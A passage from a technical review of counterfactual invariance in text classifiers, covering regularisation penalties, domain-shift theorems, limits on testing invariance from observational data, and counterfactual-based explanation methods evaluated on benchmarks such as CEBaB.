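Veitch and colleagues tested the penalties on BERT, a pretrained language model that they fine-tuned as a classifier. For an exact test, they used the artificial attribute described earlier, a suffix on common words such as "the". They cut Amazon clothing reviews to their first twenty tokens, chose a suffix for each at random, and resampled the reviews until P(Y = Z) was 0.3, where Y indicates a high star rating and Z the suffix. This left 13,315 training examples.

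These data are anti-causal, so the conditional penalty is the one that matches their causal direction. It reduced the flip rate under swapped suffixes to 1.4%, compared with 2.8% at best for the marginal penalty. The conditional penalty's advantage is larger than this difference in flip rates, because making the marginal penalty strong enough to improve invariance also reduced accuracy.

Two further experiments used natural differences in the reviews, with the star rating now as a proxy for the unwanted sentiment Z. Y was whether readers found the review helpful in the causal version, and whether the product had the category tag "Clothing" in the anti-causal version. The stress test replaced positive adjectives with random negative ones from a list, and vice versa. In each version, the matching penalty made predictions less sensitive to these swaps. The marginal penalty made them more sensitive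 in the anti-causal version. This fits the arithmetic above, because a classifier can equalise its positive rates by responding to Z.

The classifiers were then tested on data with different associations between Y and Z. Without a penalty, accuracy fell steeply as P(Y = Z) rose from its training value of 0.3, and in the causal version it was below chance when P(Y = Z) reached 0.8. Classifiers trained with the matching penalty lost less accuracy under these shifts but were somewhat less accurate on data like the training set.

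The researchers created these associations themselves. In the anti-causal version, they selected a subset of the reviews, and in the causal version, they required different numbers of votes for positive and negative reviews to count as helpful. So they knew how strong each association was, but confounding in real data may affect the text in ways this procedure does not reproduce.

In MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, pairs whose second sentence contains a negation word such as "not" are much more likely to be labeled "contradiction". This association was already in the data, not added for the experiment. The task is anti-causal because annotators received a label and wrote a sentence to fit it. The conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy on the worst-performing combination of label and negation, and reduced overall accuracy only slightly. The marginal penalty brought no improvement.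 The gain in accuracy is evidence that the classifier relied less on negation as a shortcut, although full invariance would be the wrong goal for a necessary word such as "not".

### What carries over to new data

Invariance to genre should help when a model moves to data where genre and rating have a different association. Veitch and colleagues call two data distributions causally compatible if they share a causal graph and the same label proportions P(Y), and differ only in the confounder's distribution or the selection rule. Their domain-shift theorem concerns the most accurate invariant predictor on the training data, as measured by squared error or cross-entropy. It states that this predictor is also the most accurate invariant predictor on every causally compatible distribution, under any of three conditions:

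- The data are anti-causal.
- The data are causal and purely spurious, with selection but no confounding.
- The data are causal and purely spurious, with confounding but no selection, and the confounder's effect on Y simply adds to that of the Z-free part.

For anti-causal data, the proof uses Bayes' rule. The best prediction from the Z-free part depends on P(X_Z^⊥ | Y), which describes how people express an opinion, and on P(Y). Neither changes between compatible distributions, so the best prediction stays the same. If the new data contain a different share of favourable reviews, P(Y) changes and the best prediction can change too.

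The third condition has to exclude interactions with the confounder. If detail earned votes from clothes buyers but put off book buyers, the best way to use detail would depend on the mix of products, and a model could not learn the right rule for one mix from training data with another.

The theorem compares invariant predictors only with one another. A predictor that is not invariant can do better in every compatible domain, as an example from Veitch and colleagues shows. Let the text be a single bit, X = AND(Y, Z), which is 1 only when both Y and Z are 1. Then X = 1 implies that Y = 1, whatever the association between Y and Z. But changing Z can change X, so an invariant predictor must always give the same output. With balanced labels and P(Y = Z) = 0.3, the rule f = X is right 65% of the time, while a constant answer is right 50% of the time.

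If the association is purely spurious and every value of Z that occurs appears with more than one label, the best invariant predictor also has the smallest worst-case error over all compatible distributions. A predictor that benefits from a positive correlation between Y and Z becomes less accurate when the correlation turns negative. In the film example, using the genre to guess that Y ≠ Z is right for 70% of reviews when P(Y = Z) is 0.3 and for 20% when it is 0.8.

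*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to text from several sources, such as clinical notes from different hospitals. If one hospital deliberately collects notes about substance abuse during training and then returns to its ordinary mix of patients, a classifier that has learned to recognise the hospital will overestimate substance abuse there. Tan and colleagues compared many training methods as the link between source and label changed, and removing that link from the training data remained a strong baseline. In anti-causal data, removing the link also means that the two signatures no longer conflict, because a perfect predictor has the same positive rate for every value of Z once Y and Z are independent.

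### Attributes and labels with many values

The MMD penalties compare a few groups, so they suit attributes such as genre better than a sentiment score between 0 and 1. *Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors* (Quinzan, Casolo and colleagues, 2022) replaces them with a penalty called HSCIC, which also works for continuous variables and for several variables at once. HSCIC represents each probability distribution as a point in an abstract space, called its kernel mean embedding. At each value of the conditioning variables, it measures the distance between the embedding of the actual joint distribution and the embedding that independence would produce. With suitable kernels, HSCIC is zero exactly when the conditional independence holds.

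Quinzan and colleagues also derive a sufficient condition for a weaker, distributional form of invariance. Let V be the other observed variables and C a set of variables that blocks the non-causal paths from Z and V to the label. If f(X) ⊥ (Z, V) | C, then for cases with the same observed V, the prediction would have the same distribution under every value of Z.

This result depends on a known causal graph and on the untestable assumption that each observed case corresponds to exactly one value of the hidden noise. Under this assumption, two customers who wrote the same review of a Mexican restaurant would also have written the same review of an Indian one. For the graphs of Veitch and colleagues, the result also requires that Y and Z have no confounder, although confounding is one of the main reasons for wanting invariance. When Quinzan and colleagues violated this requirement in an experiment,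 their method still performed about as well as the MMD penalties.

Conditional penalties are also hard to estimate during training, because a neural network sees only a small batch of examples at each step. If Y is the number of helpful votes, hardly any two reviews in a batch will have the same Y. Pogodin, Deka and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning*, move the difficult part out of the training loop. Their penalty, CIRCE, starts with a regression on held-out data that predicts features of Z from Y. Subtracting the prediction leaves a residual,

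ζ(Y, Z) = ψ(Y, Z) − E[ψ(Y, Z) | Y],

where ψ is a fixed set of features. In the review example, ζ is the part of the sentiment that the number of votes does not explain. Training then penalises any covariance between ζ and the network's internal representation of the text, φ(X). With sufficiently rich features, the penalty is zero if and only if φ(X) ⊥ Z | Y.

HSCIC needs three times as many regressions as CIRCE, and two of them must be repeated for every batch. But CIRCE enforces only the conditional signature, so it is unsuitable for confounded causal data. Pogodin and colleagues evaluated CIRCE on Quinzan and colleagues' benchmarks and on images, so its value for text is less certain.

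### Who decides which way the arrow points?

Similar tasks can be assigned opposite causal directions. Veitch and colleagues treat a product's category as a cause of its reviews. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) treats a news article's category as an effect of its wording, but a film's genre as a cause of its plot description. Clinical notes can fit either direction. The data are anti-causal if the label is the patient's drug use, which leads the doctor to mention it, and causal if the label comes from an annotator who reads the note. Tan and colleagues enforce f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, whereas the theorem of Veitch and colleagues gives f(X) ⊥ Z for confounded causal data.

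Grunenwald and colleagues tested a method that does not require this choice. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) uses training data from several environments, such as different websites, and looks for a representation on which one classifier is optimal in all of them. The practical version minimises

Σ_e [R_e(Φ) + λ ‖∇_w R_e(w · Φ)‖²], evaluated at w = 1,

where R_e is the error in environment e and Φ gives the model's scores. The second term is large if multiplying all the scores by a slightly different number would reduce the error. Suppose a shortcut is right 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. A model that trusts it equally in both will be overconfident in the first and underconfident in the second, so it pays the penalty.

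One study added shortcuts to three text datasets in three ways: the label generated the shortcut, a confounder generated it, or selection linked it to the label. At test time, the shortcut's correlation with the label was reversed. IRM beat ordinary training in all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut type, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points, but did worse by 2.2 to 11.7 points on data like the training set. It also succeeded on the anti-causal film data, but only with class proportions held constant across environments, which is the same condition on P(Y) as in the domain-shift theorem. The environments must also differ in how strongly the shortcut predicts the label, because otherwise IRM's penalty cannot detect it.

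Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, try to learn the causal structure together with the classifier. Their method, SaCRL, considers three conditions on the representation φ(X), where E is the environment:

- φ(X) ⊥ E | Y, if the label causes the features.
- Y ⊥ E | φ(X), if the features cause the label and a confounder affects those features.
- φ(X) ⊥ E, if the features cause the label and a confounder affects the label but not those features.

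The idea is that an accurate predictor can satisfy the condition for the true graph but not the other two. SaCRL measures the representation's violation V_k of each condition k and weights that condition in proportion to exp(−βV_k). As β grows during training, the weight concentrates on the condition with the smallest violation.

"Structure-agnostic" therefore means the analyst replaces the assumption of a single graph with other assumptions. The true graph must be one of the three candidates, and the environment must act through the confounders without directly changing the relation between X and Y. The environments need labels and must differ in P(X), P(X | Y) and P(Y | X). The data must be faithful, meaning they show no independences beyond those the graph implies. The tests that condition on a variable also assume additive noise.

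Under these and some technical assumptions, Behnam and Wang show that the probability of choosing the right graph is at least 1 − 6 exp(−nη²/(2048κ⁴)). Here n is the number of examples per environment, κ bounds the kernel, and η is the smallest violation that a wrong condition forces on an accurate predictor. Nobody knows η for a real dataset. With κ = 1 and η = 0.1, the bound reaches 95% only at about 980,000 examples per environment.

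The method needs far less data in simulations. It chose the right graph at least 89% of the time with a total of 2,000 examples from three environments. With only two environments, accuracy on one type of graph fell from 89% to 71.5%.

The tests on images are less persuasive. In Colored MNIST, a model must tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Colour predicts the label well in training but is misleading at test time. SaCRL chose the anti-causal graph in 92% of runs and scored 45.2%, against 27.2% for ordinary training, but random guessing would score about 50%. CIRCE, which enforces the condition that SaCRL usually selected, scored 10.3%. These data cannot identify the graph, because only the colouring differs between environments and the shape of the digit therefore satisfies all three conditions. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, Behnam and Wang's own test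 rejected all three conditions as exact descriptions of the data. They did not test the method on text.

SaCRL's conditions also concern the environment E, whereas counterfactual invariance concerns the attribute Z. Veitch and colleagues warn against confusing the two. If Z is a review's score and E is the website the review came from, a model may need to ignore the score when judging the review's quality. It need not ignore the website, because review quality may really differ between sites.

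## Can observational data show that a model is invariant?

A classifier that lacks the independence signature of its causal graph is not invariant. But Fawkes and Evans prove that a classifier with this signature need not be invariant, or even nearly so.

Suppose a classifier predicts "favourable" for long reviews of Mexican restaurants and short reviews of Indian ones, and "unfavourable" for all others. If half of the reviews of each cuisine are long, it predicts "favourable" for half of each cuisine's reviews, so its predictions are independent of cuisine. Whether it is invariant to cuisine depends on how long each review would have been if its writer had reviewed the other cuisine. If every review would have been the same length, every prediction would flip. If every long review would have been short and every short one long, no prediction would change. The second case would be odd, but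 the collected reviews can't rule it out.

### Matching distributions, opposite outcomes

Fawkes and Evans compare three definitions of invariance. Let Ŷ(z) be the outcome when an intervention sets the attribute to z.

- Almost-sure invariance requires Ŷ(z) = Ŷ(z′) with probability one. It applies to any outcome, including a human decision.
- Functional invariance, the definition of Veitch and colleagues, applies the same requirement to a classifier's output f(X).
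- Distributional invariance requires only equal frequencies among cases that share the same observed variables W and the same actual attribute: P(Ŷ(z) = y | W = w, Z = z) = P(Ŷ(z′) = y | W = w, Z = z).

Almost-sure invariance implies distributional invariance, but distributional invariance doesn't imply almost-sure invariance. In Fawkes and Evans's counterexample, Z and U are independent fair coins and the outcome Ŷ is Z ⊕ U (exclusive or), which equals 1 when exactly one of the coins is 1. Whether Z is set to 0 or 1, the outcome is 1 half the time, so the distributions match. But for any fixed U, changing Z changes the outcome, so P(Ŷ(0) = Ŷ(1)) = 0. The length classifier behaves this way if U is the length of the review and writers keep to their usual length.

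The definitions coincide when W contains the outcome. Among reviews that received a 1, the actual outcome is 1 with certainty, so the counterfactual outcome has the same distribution only if it is also 1 with certainty. The definitions also coincide when we condition on the full text, because the text determines the classifier's prediction.

Of the definitions, only distributional invariance given W can be tested with observational data. If W is a valid adjustment set, meaning it accounts for all the confounding between the attribute and the outcome, then this invariance is equivalent to the independence Ŷ ⊥ Z | W. An analyst who knows the graph can check this independence in observational data. The equivalence fails when W includes a variable through which the attribute affects the outcome, such as the text.

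### How much disagreement can the same data hide?

Fawkes and Evans work out the simplest case in full, with a binary attribute, a binary outcome and no confounding. A review's prediction can respond to the cuisine in only four ways. Let p₀ be the share of Mexican reviews (Z = 0) with prediction 0, and p₁ the share of Indian reviews (Z = 1) with prediction 0.

| Response | Prediction if Z = 0 | Prediction if Z = 1 | Share of reviews |
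|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | λ |
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 − p₀ − p₁ + λ |
| Copies Z | 0 | 1 | p₀ − λ |
| Reverses Z | 1 | 0 | p₁ − λ |

The data supply p₀ and p₁, and the four shares must add up to one. That makes three equations for four unknowns, so λ remains free. Since no share can be negative, λ lies between max(0, p₀ + p₁ − 1) and min(p₀, p₁). The predictions agree for the reviews in the first two rows:

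P(Ŷ(0) = Ŷ(1)) = 1 − p₀ − p₁ + 2λ.

If the predictions are independent of cuisine, so that p₀ = p₁ = p, agreement can be anything from |1 − 2p| to 1.

| p | λ | Always 0 | Always 1 | Copies Z | Reverses Z | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
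| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When p = 0.5, the same data fit both a classifier that never changes its prediction and one that always does. The classifier is invariant exactly when λ = p, but every value of λ implies the same frequencies, so more reviews would not show whether it is invariant.

With p = 0.9, agreement is at least 0.8, because only 10% of reviews receive a 1 under each cuisine, so at most 20% can receive different predictions. If p is unknown, independence implies no bound, because p could be 0.5, when agreement can be as low as 0.

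If a filter flags 2% of comments about each of two groups, and nothing confounds group and text, then at least 96% of its decisions would stay the same if the group were changed. But every comment it flags might still have passed if it had concerned the other group. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derived the general bounds for questions of this kind. In this example, their formula places the probability that a flagged comment would otherwise have passed between 0 and 1. They also showed that their bounds are sharp, so they can't be narrowed without further assumptions.

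### The general results

Three propositions extend the example. Proposition 4.4 concerns almost-sure invariance and has two parts:

- No set of independences implies any bound on P(Ŷ(z) = Ŷ(z′)), even for a binary outcome. To prove this, Fawkes and Evans take the example with p = 0.5 and add any number of unrelated variables. The enlarged model has every independence one could ask for, and agreement can still take any value from 0 to 1.
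- Among the discrete causal models that satisfy the independences implied by invariance, the invariant ones have Lebesgue measure zero. Lebesgue measure generalises length and volume. In the example, it is the length of a single point, λ = p, within an interval of possible values.

Proposition 4.5 extends the first part to classifiers. No set of independences implies that a non-constant function f is invariant, and if f is binary, no set of independences implies any bound on how often f(X(z)) and f(X(z′)) agree.

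A function is always invariant if it uses only inputs that Z does not affect, directly or indirectly. Fawkes and Evans prove in Proposition 4.6 that almost all discrete causal models have no other invariant functions. They express the invariance of a given function as a polynomial equation in the model's probabilities. A polynomial is zero either everywhere or only on a set of measure zero, so a function that changes its output in one model is invariant only on a set of models with measure zero. They construct such a model for any function that uses an affected input. Because there are finitely many functions, these sets together still have measure zero.

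Veitch and colleagues recommended enforcing the signature despite this gap because it worked well in their experiments. Their evidence came from counterfactual pairs. A neural network may satisfy the penalty most easily by ignoring the artificial suffixes in those experiments, but it could do so just as well by responding to them in opposite ways on different reviews.

### Is a written review a typical causal model?

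Proposition 4.6 looks discouraging for text. Cuisine affects the review as a whole, so if we treat the review as a single variable, almost no causal model allows a useful invariant classifier. How much this matters depends on whether real writing follows a typical causal model or one of the exceptions.

Suppose a language has only four reviews: "good Mexican food", "bad Mexican food", "good Indian food" and "bad Indian food". A response function specifies which review a person would write for each cuisine. There are 4² = 16 such functions, and a causal model assigns a probability to each. "Almost all" refers to volume in the space of these probabilities, and almost every point gives all 16 functions a positive probability. One function describes a person who would write "good Mexican food" after a Mexican meal and "bad Indian food" after an Indian meal. Another describes a person who would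 write "good Indian food" after a Mexican meal. When all 16 functions have positive probability, any review can be the counterfactual of any other, so an invariant classifier must give all four the same score.

A mechanism that edits one word in a fixed sentence pairs "good Mexican food" with "good Indian food" and "bad Mexican food" with "bad Indian food", and gives the other 14 response functions zero probability. Models with this mechanism have zero volume in the space of models, so the proposition does not apply to them. Under this mechanism, a classifier that uses only the word "good" or "bad" is both invariant and useful.

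Fawkes and Evans give a numerical example with the same structure. Let X = 2Z + N, where Z and N are each 0 or 1. Z determines whether X comes from {0, 1} or {2, 3}, but N alone determines whether X is odd or even. A prediction based on the parity of X is therefore invariant, even though Z affects X. They use the example to show that invariance need not remove the path from Z through X to the outcome. The example also illustrates the exceptions to Proposition 4.6, in which Z changes one aspect of the input and leaves another exactly intact.

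Swapping a word in a template is a special case, because the template is designed so that the rest of the text stays the same. Natural reviews are harder. In Luo and colleagues' data, adjectives varied with cuisine, so changing the cuisine may well change some of the words that express the opinion.

Even then, the failure may be small. Suppose 1% of people would write "good Mexican food" or "bad Indian food", while everyone else keeps the same adjective. The three pairings together connect all four reviews, so only a constant classifier is exactly invariant. But a classifier that uses only the adjective still gives the same prediction for 99% of people when the cuisine changes. Proposition 4.6 concerns exact equality and does not limit how close a useful classifier can come to it.

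### The causal hierarchy

These results are a special case of a more general problem. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, sort causal questions into three layers, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

| Layer | Example for a review classifier |
|---|---|
| 1. Association | How do scores differ between reviews of Mexican and Indian restaurants? |
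| 2. Intervention | How would they differ if we sent customers to restaurants at random? |
| 3. Counterfactual | Would this customer's review have received the same score at the other restaurant? |

A higher layer "collapses" to a lower one when the facts at the lower layer are enough to answer every question at the higher one. The causal hierarchy theorem states that the set of causal models in which any collapse occurs has measure zero. Equivalently, a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of a collapse. Bareinboim and colleagues conclude that answering a question at one layer generally takes knowledge from that layer or above.

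In one of their examples, a patient took a treatment and died. In one model, a coin flip decides whether a patient lives, regardless of treatment. In the other, half of the patients survive only if treated and the other half only if untreated. Both predict the same records and the same randomised trial results, with half of each group surviving. But without the treatment, this patient would certainly have died in the first model and certainly have lived in the second. The two models correspond to the rows λ = 0.5 and λ = 0, respectively, in the table for p = 0.5. Sending customers to restaurants at random would therefore remove confounding but not reveal λ.

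The theorem guarantees that some higher-layer question stays open in a typical model, but it does not identify which one, so it does not by itself show that invariance is untestable. The response-function example shows that agreement between two versions of a text is one of the open questions.

Exceptions exist here too. If an outcome always copies its cause, the data rule out any other response, and if a classifier is constant, p = 1 forces agreement to be 1. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) proves a version of the theorem that does not use volume, showing that the models with a collapse form a "meager" set, the standard topological notion of a negligible set. Neither volume nor meagerness measures how plausibly a mechanism describes English.

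Bareinboim and colleagues also caution that the theorem does not prove causal inference is impossible. Much of the field consists of finding assumptions that make it possible.

### What ordinary data can rule out

Observational data can refute invariance, given a causal graph. Suppose a model predicts 0 for 90% of reviews of Mexican food but only 50% of reviews of Indian food, and nothing confounds cuisine and text. Then λ, the share of reviews that would get a 0 under both cuisines, lies between 0.4 and 0.5. Agreement, the share that would get the same prediction under both, lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Changing the cuisine would therefore change at least 40% of the predictions, however the writers would have written about the other cuisine. In general, agreement cannot exceed 1 − |p₀ − p₁|, where p₀ and p₁ are the shares of 0 predictions in the two groups.

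*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. In 1973 the graduate school admitted about 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. Within departments the rates did not differ significantly. The overall gap arose because women more often applied to departments that were hard to get into.

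If no hidden factor affects both the choice of department and the decision, then a decision that ignores sex must be independent of sex within each department. Data that violate this condition would refute fairness under all four definitions that Bhadane and colleagues consider, but if the data satisfy it, fairness remains "undecidable" under the three causal definitions. Bhadane and colleagues give a model in which the decision is S ⊕ D ⊕ U, where S is sex, D is one of two departments and U is a fair coin. Men and women are admitted at the same rate within each department, yet changing any applicant's sex while keeping the department fixed would reverse the decision.

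Hidden factors are likely, however. Technical skill could influence both where people apply and whether they get in. Comparing applicants within a department then creates an association between sex and skill, because department is a collider. Bhadane and colleagues replace the independence test with an inequality that must hold for every department d if sex does not affect its decisions (A = 1 means admission):

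max_s P(D = d, A = 1 | S = s) + max_s P(D = d, A = 0 | S = s) ≤ 1.

Suppose 60% of men apply to a department and are admitted, while 60% of women apply and are rejected. If sex made no difference to the decision, the group who would apply and be admitted as men could not overlap with the group who would apply and be rejected as women. But two groups that each contain 60% of people must overlap, so sex does make a difference.

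Bhadane and colleagues drew a million sets of probabilities consistent with the Berkeley admissions data for the six largest departments, and none violated the inequality. They conclude that these data cannot show whether admissions were fair. The inequality is also a weak test, because a department can fail it only if the share of men who apply there and the share of women who apply there add up to more than 100%, which is unlikely when applicants are spread over six departments.

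The interpretation of a failed test would also depend on the causal graph. If an unmeasured factor were linked to both sex and admission, fair decisions could violate the inequality. The same would be true of a text classifier, with the text's topic in place of the department.

### Assumptions that would settle the question

One way to identify λ is to assume monotonicity, which means that changing the attribute in one direction can raise the prediction but never lower it. This removes the "reverses Z" row from the table, so λ = p₁. If the predictions are also independent of the attribute, λ = p and agreement is 1. Tian and Pearl prove more generally that, without confounding, monotonicity makes their three probabilities of causation identifiable. The assumption might suit a filter where mentioning a particular group can cause a comment to be flagged but never prevent it. It is false for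 the length classifier, because the same change of cuisine raises the prediction for some reviews and lowers it for others.

For continuous scores, the corresponding assumption is often implicit in the notation. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) responds to a paper that claimed the two criteria were equivalent. Silva's counterexample amounts to a common adjustment. Suppose raw scores are normally distributed for each cuisine, and a developer subtracts the cuisine's average from each score and divides by the cuisine's standard deviation. The adjusted scores then have the same distribution for both cuisines.

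If a customer has an adjusted score of 2, their adjusted score under a different cuisine would have followed a normal distribution with mean 2ρ and variance 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the customer's two potential raw scores. If ρ = 1, the score would still be 2. If ρ = 0.5, it would average 1, and if ρ = 0, the original score would give no information about the score under the other cuisine. Nobody observes both scores for the same customer, so ρ cannot be estimated from any amount of observational data.

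Many causal models avoid this problem by writing X = Z + ε, with the same noise term ε for every value of Z. This assumes that ρ = 1. If each value of Z had its own noise term, the data and the results of every experiment could look the same. Silva quotes the original paper on counterfactual fairness, which warned that such assumptions are "in general unfalsifiable even if interventional data for all variables is available".

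A related assumption, invertibility, is that each observed case fits only one value of the hidden noise, as in Quinzan and colleagues' result. *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions* (2024) uses this assumption to reduce the many possible counterfactuals of an input to a single value, x′ = G(x, a, a′), where a is the actual attribute and a′ is the alternative. The assumption is strong for text, and it fails for the straightforward and sarcastic reviewers in Mouli and colleagues' example.

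In *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle*, Montagna and Locatello (2026) prove that a base dataset and two others from sufficiently different environments are enough to identify the causal graph and its mechanisms, and therefore to compute counterfactuals. They assume that the mechanisms are smooth, invertible and the same across environments, that the distribution of every noise term changes, and that there are no hidden common causes and no selection. They tested the result on synthetic data. Text is discrete and often comes with confounding or selection, so the result does not apply to it directly.

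Analysts who don't want to make such assumptions can report a range. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, first use the data to find a set of plausible causal graphs and discard those that contradict domain knowledge. They then sample many causal models that fit the data and report the interval in which the fairness measure falls.

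They applied the method to COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Changing race to African-American had a positive "spurious" effect on the score, meaning that race and the score are associated through common causes such as birthplace. Changing age from young to old had a negative direct effect, and only this result is evidence that the score responds to the attribute itself.

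The method handles categorical variables, such as race and type of prior record. Whole texts would be much harder to handle, because 1,000 possible texts and a two-valued attribute already give a million response functions. An analyst would first have to reduce each text to a few categories.

### Experiments that produce both versions

Some experiments can sample directly from the third layer. In *Counterfactual Realizability*, Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025) characterise the counterfactual distributions that physical experiments can sample from, challenging the common belief that there are none. Their follow-up, *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* (2026), examines what such samples can identify or bound. Separate samples of each version are not enough to show invariance. Under the definition in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026), a distribution is realizable only if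 the available operations also reproduce the dependence between counterfactuals for the same unit.

Whether an evaluator can obtain both versions of a review depends on who or what writes it. No experiment can give a customer the same first meal at two restaurants. But if a program inserts the attribute into a template, as with the artificial suffixes, the evaluator can generate both versions and so observe their joint distribution, which observational data don't determine, for as many templates as they test.

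Text written by a language model falls in between. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (2025) represents the model as structural equations with explicit noise. To choose each token, the model adds a separate random number from the Gumbel distribution to each candidate's log-probability and picks the candidate with the largest total. Intervening on the model and generating again with the same random numbers gives the counterfactual string. For a string that already exists, an algorithm draws random numbers that could have produced it.

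The pairs depend on this choice of noise. Another sampling procedure could give every string the same probability but pair the strings differently. If the software sampled with Gumbel noise and recorded it, the counterfactual is a matter of fact. Otherwise, the noise mechanism is an assumption that we cannot confirm from the strings alone.

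## How can an attribute's effect be estimated without true counterfactual texts?

An evaluator who cannot obtain X(Indian) can still estimate how much the cuisine affects a classifier's output by using a substitute for the missing review. Researchers who explain models' behaviour often do this. They call the attribute a concept and usually want to know how large its effect is rather than whether it is exactly zero.

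The average causal concept effect compares a model's mean output after an intervention gives every text the value z′ with its mean output after an intervention gives every text the value z:

CaCE(z → z′) = E[f(X(z′))] − E[f(X(z))].

Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, also use an individual effect, for a text x that already exists and has the value z:

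ICaCE(x, z → z′) = E[f(X(z′)) | x] − f(x).

If a classifier gives a review three stars and would give four to the version with a friendlier waiter, the individual effect of the service is one star. The formula uses an expectation because one text can have several counterfactuals, as in the example of the sarcastic reviewers.

The methods differ mainly in what they use for the first term, the output on the missing text.

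| Method | What replaces the output on the missing text |
|---|---|
| Human editing | The output on a version that a person edited |
| Matching | The output on someone else's text that has the value z′ |
| Rewriting | The output on a version that a language model edited |
| Concept erasure | The output after removing the concept from the model's internal representation of x |
| Causal proxy model | The output of a second model, trained to predict what the first would do |
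| Double rewriting | The output on a rewrite, compared with a second rewrite instead of with x |

### Human edits

For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid crowdworkers to write counterfactual versions of 2,299 reviews of 1,084 restaurants from the booking site OpenTable. Workers edited each review to make one aspect of the meal (food, service, ambiance or noise) positive, negative or unmentioned, and kept everything else the same. In a simplified example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter", and the rating falls from four stars to two.

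The originals and edits together came to 15,089 texts. Five workers labelled the aspects of each text, and five gave it an overall star rating. For 99% of the edits, a majority agreed that the aspect had the intended value.

Abraham and colleagues used these pairs to measure how much an aspect affects both human ratings and the predictions of a fine-tuned BERT classifier. The figures are average changes in stars when the aspect goes from negative to positive.

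| Aspect | Human ratings | BERT's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues consider the two columns well aligned, and the aspects have the same order in both. But the classifier's response to service is 45% larger than the human one, so a classifier can use the right features and still give some of them too much weight.

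CEBaB's main purpose is to test other estimators. Each estimator predicts how an edit to an individual review will change a model's output, without seeing the edited review. Its error is the distance between the predicted change and the actual one. Three distances are used, which measure errors in the effect's direction, its size, and both together. The simplest estimator, which uses another customer's review in place of the edited one, performed best overall.

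### Other people's reviews

To estimate the effect of friendlier service on a review that praises the food, this baseline looks for another review that praises both the food and the service. It predicts each review's aspects with a classifier, then picks at random among the reviews that differ from the original on service but match it on every other aspect. Holding the other aspects fixed removes confounding from those aspects.

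The second customer will still have a different vocabulary and a different amount to say. If a classifier ignores service but marks down long reviews, almost any single pair will show a "service effect". Such differences cancel over many pairs only if they are unrelated to service. For this reason, Gat and colleagues average over the K best matches:

estimated ICaCE = (1/K) Σ_k f(x_k) − f(x),

where x_1, …, x_K are the matched reviews.

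They also trained a text encoder to find better matches, using four kinds of comparison text for each review. ChatGPT wrote good counterfactuals, which change only the intended aspect, and bad ones, which change another. The other two kinds were real reviews whose other aspects either agreed with the original's or did not. The encoder learned to place the good counterfactuals closest to the original, then the real reviews that agreed, then the bad counterfactuals and the real reviews that disagreed.

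On CEBaB, the average error was 0.66 for a random match, 0.58 for the baseline and 0.52 for the trained encoder. Using ten matches instead of one reduced these errors to 0.54, 0.49 and 0.46. When Gat and colleagues added the human-edited reviews to the pool, the encoder's error dropped to 0.09. The encoder can therefore find a good counterfactual when one is available, but a collection of ordinary reviews rarely contains one.

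### Rewriting with a language model

Language models can write a counterfactual for each text. The prompt names the concept to change and, where the causal graph is known, specifies how to handle the other concepts. Confounders have to stay fixed. Mediators, which the concept affects and which in turn affect the text, should be free to change if the goal is to measure the total effect.

Gat and colleagues illustrate this with a patient's message to a doctor. One disease causes both a cough and a loss of taste, and a bad cough can cause a sore throat. A rewritten message used to estimate the cough's total effect on a diagnostic classifier should keep the loss of taste but may drop the sore throat. One used to estimate only the direct effect should keep both.

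On CEBaB, rewriting did much better than matching. ChatGPT's error was 0.32, or 0.30 when the prompt included three examples. A much smaller model fine-tuned on human edits reached 0.28. But rewriting was slower, with ChatGPT taking about 245 seconds to explain 100 predictions and the trained encoder taking 0.27 seconds.

Sometimes an evaluator needs only the order of the effects, for example whether a hiring model responds more to gender than to experience. Gat and colleagues call a method order-faithful if its expected scores rank every two interventions in the same order as their true average effects. They prove that estimates from an approximate counterfactual x̃(z′) have this property if

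f(x̃(z′)) = f(X(z′)) + ε, with E[ε] = 0.

Under this condition the errors average out, so the expected estimate equals the CaCE and the ranking is correct. The condition applies only to the model's output, so rewrites can change the punctuation of every sentence and still satisfy it, provided these changes don't shift the average output. The same set of rewrites may therefore be adequate for one classifier but misleading for another.

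The theorem holds for any causal model of the text, but it defines approximate counterfactuals as having zero-mean error. It does not show that rewrites by ChatGPT or any other rewriter meet this definition. Suppose the true effects of two concepts are 0.10 and 0.05, and the rewriter's side effects add 0.08 to the second estimate only. The estimates are then 0.10 and 0.13, which reverses their order. Adding 0.08 to both would preserve the order, so zero-mean error is sufficient but not necessary for ranking the effects correctly in expectation. A small sample can still put two similar effects in the wrong order.

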